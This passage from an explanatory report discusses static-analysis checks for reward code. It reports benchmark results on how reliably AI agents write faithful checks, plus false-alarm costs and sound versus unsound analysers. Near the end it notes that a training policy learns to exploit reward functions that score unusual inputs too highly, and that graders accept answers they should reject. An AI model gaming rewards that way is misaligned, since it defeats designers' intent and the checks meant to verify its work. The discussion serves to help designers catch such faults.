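Better checks would flag fewer correct terms, and language models can write checks easily. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different project from SpecGuard, measured how reliable such checks are on 291 tasks from 13 Python repositories. In each task, an AI agent receives one written requirement, the repository and a reference implementation, then writes executable checks and a set of inputs to run them on.

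Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on the correct implementation, a faulty one that had passed the repository's own tests, and alternatives that differ from the correct one only in ways the requirement allows. They counted a false alarm when the checks rejected the correct implementation or one of the alternatives. They considered an agent's checks faithful if the checks caught the fault and raised no false alarm.

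| Agent | Tasks where the checks caught the fault | Tasks with a false alarm | Tasks with faithful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |

If its rates held for the 1,000 invented reward terms, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best detector, would give about 41 real warnings and 219 false alarms, so only 16% of its warnings would be real. This comparison is rough because Zhong and colleagues chose faults that are hard to find and counted a false alarm even if the checks rejected only an unusual correct implementation. In a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected the ordinary correct implementation in only 4%.

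Most false alarms came from checks that enforced something not in the requirement, often a detail of the reference implementation. Weak checks also caused many of the missed faults. Zhong and colleagues ran the agents' checks on inputs known to expose the faults, and three of the four agents' checks still missed most of the faults they had missed before.

When the reference implementation was faulty, the agents' share of tasks with faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points in the subset of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 mostly treated a conflict between its checks and the reference as a mistake in the checks, and it caught the fault in 33% of tasks, down from 66%. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly treated the reference as wrong and still caught the fault in 78% of tasks, but its checks now rejected the correct implementation in 29% of tasks.

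A reward designer who wants an agent to check a reward program has the same problem, because the program the agent sees may be faulty. Hiding the program from the agent, as SpecGuard hides the tests, might help, but Zhong and colleagues did not try it.

A language model can also sort another tool's warnings. Before language models, *Predicting Accurate and Actionable Static Analysis Warnings*, by Ruthruff, Penix and colleagues, presented a statistical model developed with Google to predict which warnings were correct and which ones developers would act on. More recently, the CrossHair study of web applications used an AI audit to separate real bugs from false reports.

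In the example with 50 faulty terms, suppose a model keeps 90% of the real warnings and removes 80% of the false ones. About 40 real warnings and 19 false alarms remain, so the share of false alarms falls from 68% to 32%, but missed faults rise from 5 to about 10.

This works only if the model's judgment is good enough. In Rajan's tests of repaired graders, a model was right in only about half of the cases that could be checked by running the code. When a warning comes with an input, running the reward program on that input takes less compute and is more reliable than asking a model.

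If a sound tool leaves three warnings and a model dismisses them, the designer has only the model's opinion, not a guarantee, that those three places are safe. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*, a program counts as proved only if other means prove that every remaining alarm is false.

False alarms do more harm when an AI agent has to act on them. Sonar, which sells the analyser SonarQube, warns that an agent told to fix a problem that doesn't exist may introduce a real bug or keep making needless changes. In the company's own data, users marked as false only 3.2% of the 137 million issues they reviewed in 2025. The figure leaves out issues on which users gave no feedback.

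### What carries over to reward code

The findings about timing and wording probably apply to reward code too. The best time for a warning is just before the designer starts a training run, while the code is still fresh in their memory. The mill audit was almost instantaneous, so an analysis can be fast enough to run at that point. A warning that includes an input, such as d = 0.02 with a reward of 12, needs little explanation, because the designer can run the program on that input and see the result.

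Simple pattern checks are also worth borrowing. Sadowski and colleagues describe a line of Java that mixes a number into a hash, a short code calculated from an object's contents. After somebody changed the number's type, the line always produced zero, so the number no longer affected the hash. Google fixed 31 instances of this mistake. Humanoid-v4's contact cost was also always zero, although the cause may have been harder to recognise as a pattern.

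The percentage limits apply less well to reward code, because a reward function is so short that a designer can read every warning, even if all are false.

A missed fault may also cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose that checking a warning takes ten minutes, that a fault wastes an eight-hour training run, and that an hour of training costs as much as an hour of the designer's time. Checking warnings then saves money if more than one in 48 is real. In the table above, about one warning in 12 is real even for the collection with ten faulty terms. By this calculation, designers should accept far more false alarms than the Microsoft developers said they would, though with that many they might stop reading the warnings.

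A designer can resolve many warnings about a reward's size without deciding whether they are correct, by adding a guard such as max(d, 0.05). If the distance d never falls below 0.05, the guard has no effect on training. Either way, the designer acts on the warning, so it would not be a false positive under Google's definition. Guards don't help with faults that a limit can't remove, such as a reward that ignores a variable.

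When reward code has few authors, the person who reads a warning usually wrote the line, so the team rarely has Facebook's problem of finding the right person. But Google could improve its checks because thousands of engineers used them, and 162 people had contributed 733 checks to its Java compiler tool by January 2018. A small team gets too few warnings to measure a check's quality. If two of the first ten warnings are false, the 95% confidence interval for the check's true false alarm rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

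Commercial tools also come with rules that apply to almost any program, such as requiring code that acquires a lock to release it. The equivalent list for reward code is short: no NaN, no infinity and no division by zero. Designers have to write the other properties themselves. In the Microsoft survey, 79% of developers said they would add at least one kind of specification to their code if it improved the results. This is only a stated intention, but reward designers may have more reason to follow through, since writing a one-line assertion takes little time compared with the hours lost to a failed training run.

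### Whether to miss faults on purpose

Bessey and colleagues defend tools that miss some errors by design. Coverity skips code that is hard to analyse or that causes many false alarms, sometimes whole files. This let the company handle the easiest cases first and find serious errors in very large programs within hours. Bessey and colleagues argue that users seldom mind a missed error because they never see it. Users do mind when the tool misses an error they already know about or one that an earlier version found.

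Facebook made a similar choice when it built a tool to find data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. The team proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real races, but gave up on proving that a program has no races. Developers fixed over 2,500 of the reported races in the year to March 2018. In the same period, Facebook observed only three missed races in its Android code, and traced all three to mistakes in the tool itself.

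Developers of sound tools dispute the claim that such tools raise too many false alarms to be useful. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* reports that Astrée's developers removed every false alarm on Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, and *AstréeA* concludes that Astrée's results disproved the claim. The results do show that the claim is not true in general, but Astrée's developers spent years fitting the tool to one family of programs, while Coverity had to work on code its makers had never seen.

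Errors that a tool misses are much more likely to show up in reward code. In ordinary software, a fault triggered only by an unusual input may stay hidden for years because users have no reason to look for it. If a reward program scores an unusual input too highly, training makes that input more common. A tool that skips the hard parts of a reward function may therefore miss exactly the faults that the policy will learn to exploit.

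Unsound tools also tend to skip what their usual customers care least about. Developers at Microsoft ranked floating-point numbers tenth of eleven things that an analyser should not ignore. A tool that follows those priorities could easily miss the NaN and rounding faults that affect rewards.

Sound analysis is most worthwhile for the arithmetic in simulator rewards, which is short and has obvious properties to check. Graders that parse text or run a model's code are much harder to analyse, and most of their known faults involve accepting answers they should reject, which no standard list of errors includes. For those graders, tests and other tools that can miss faults are the practical choice, and somebody still has to read a sample of the answers that receive full reward during training.
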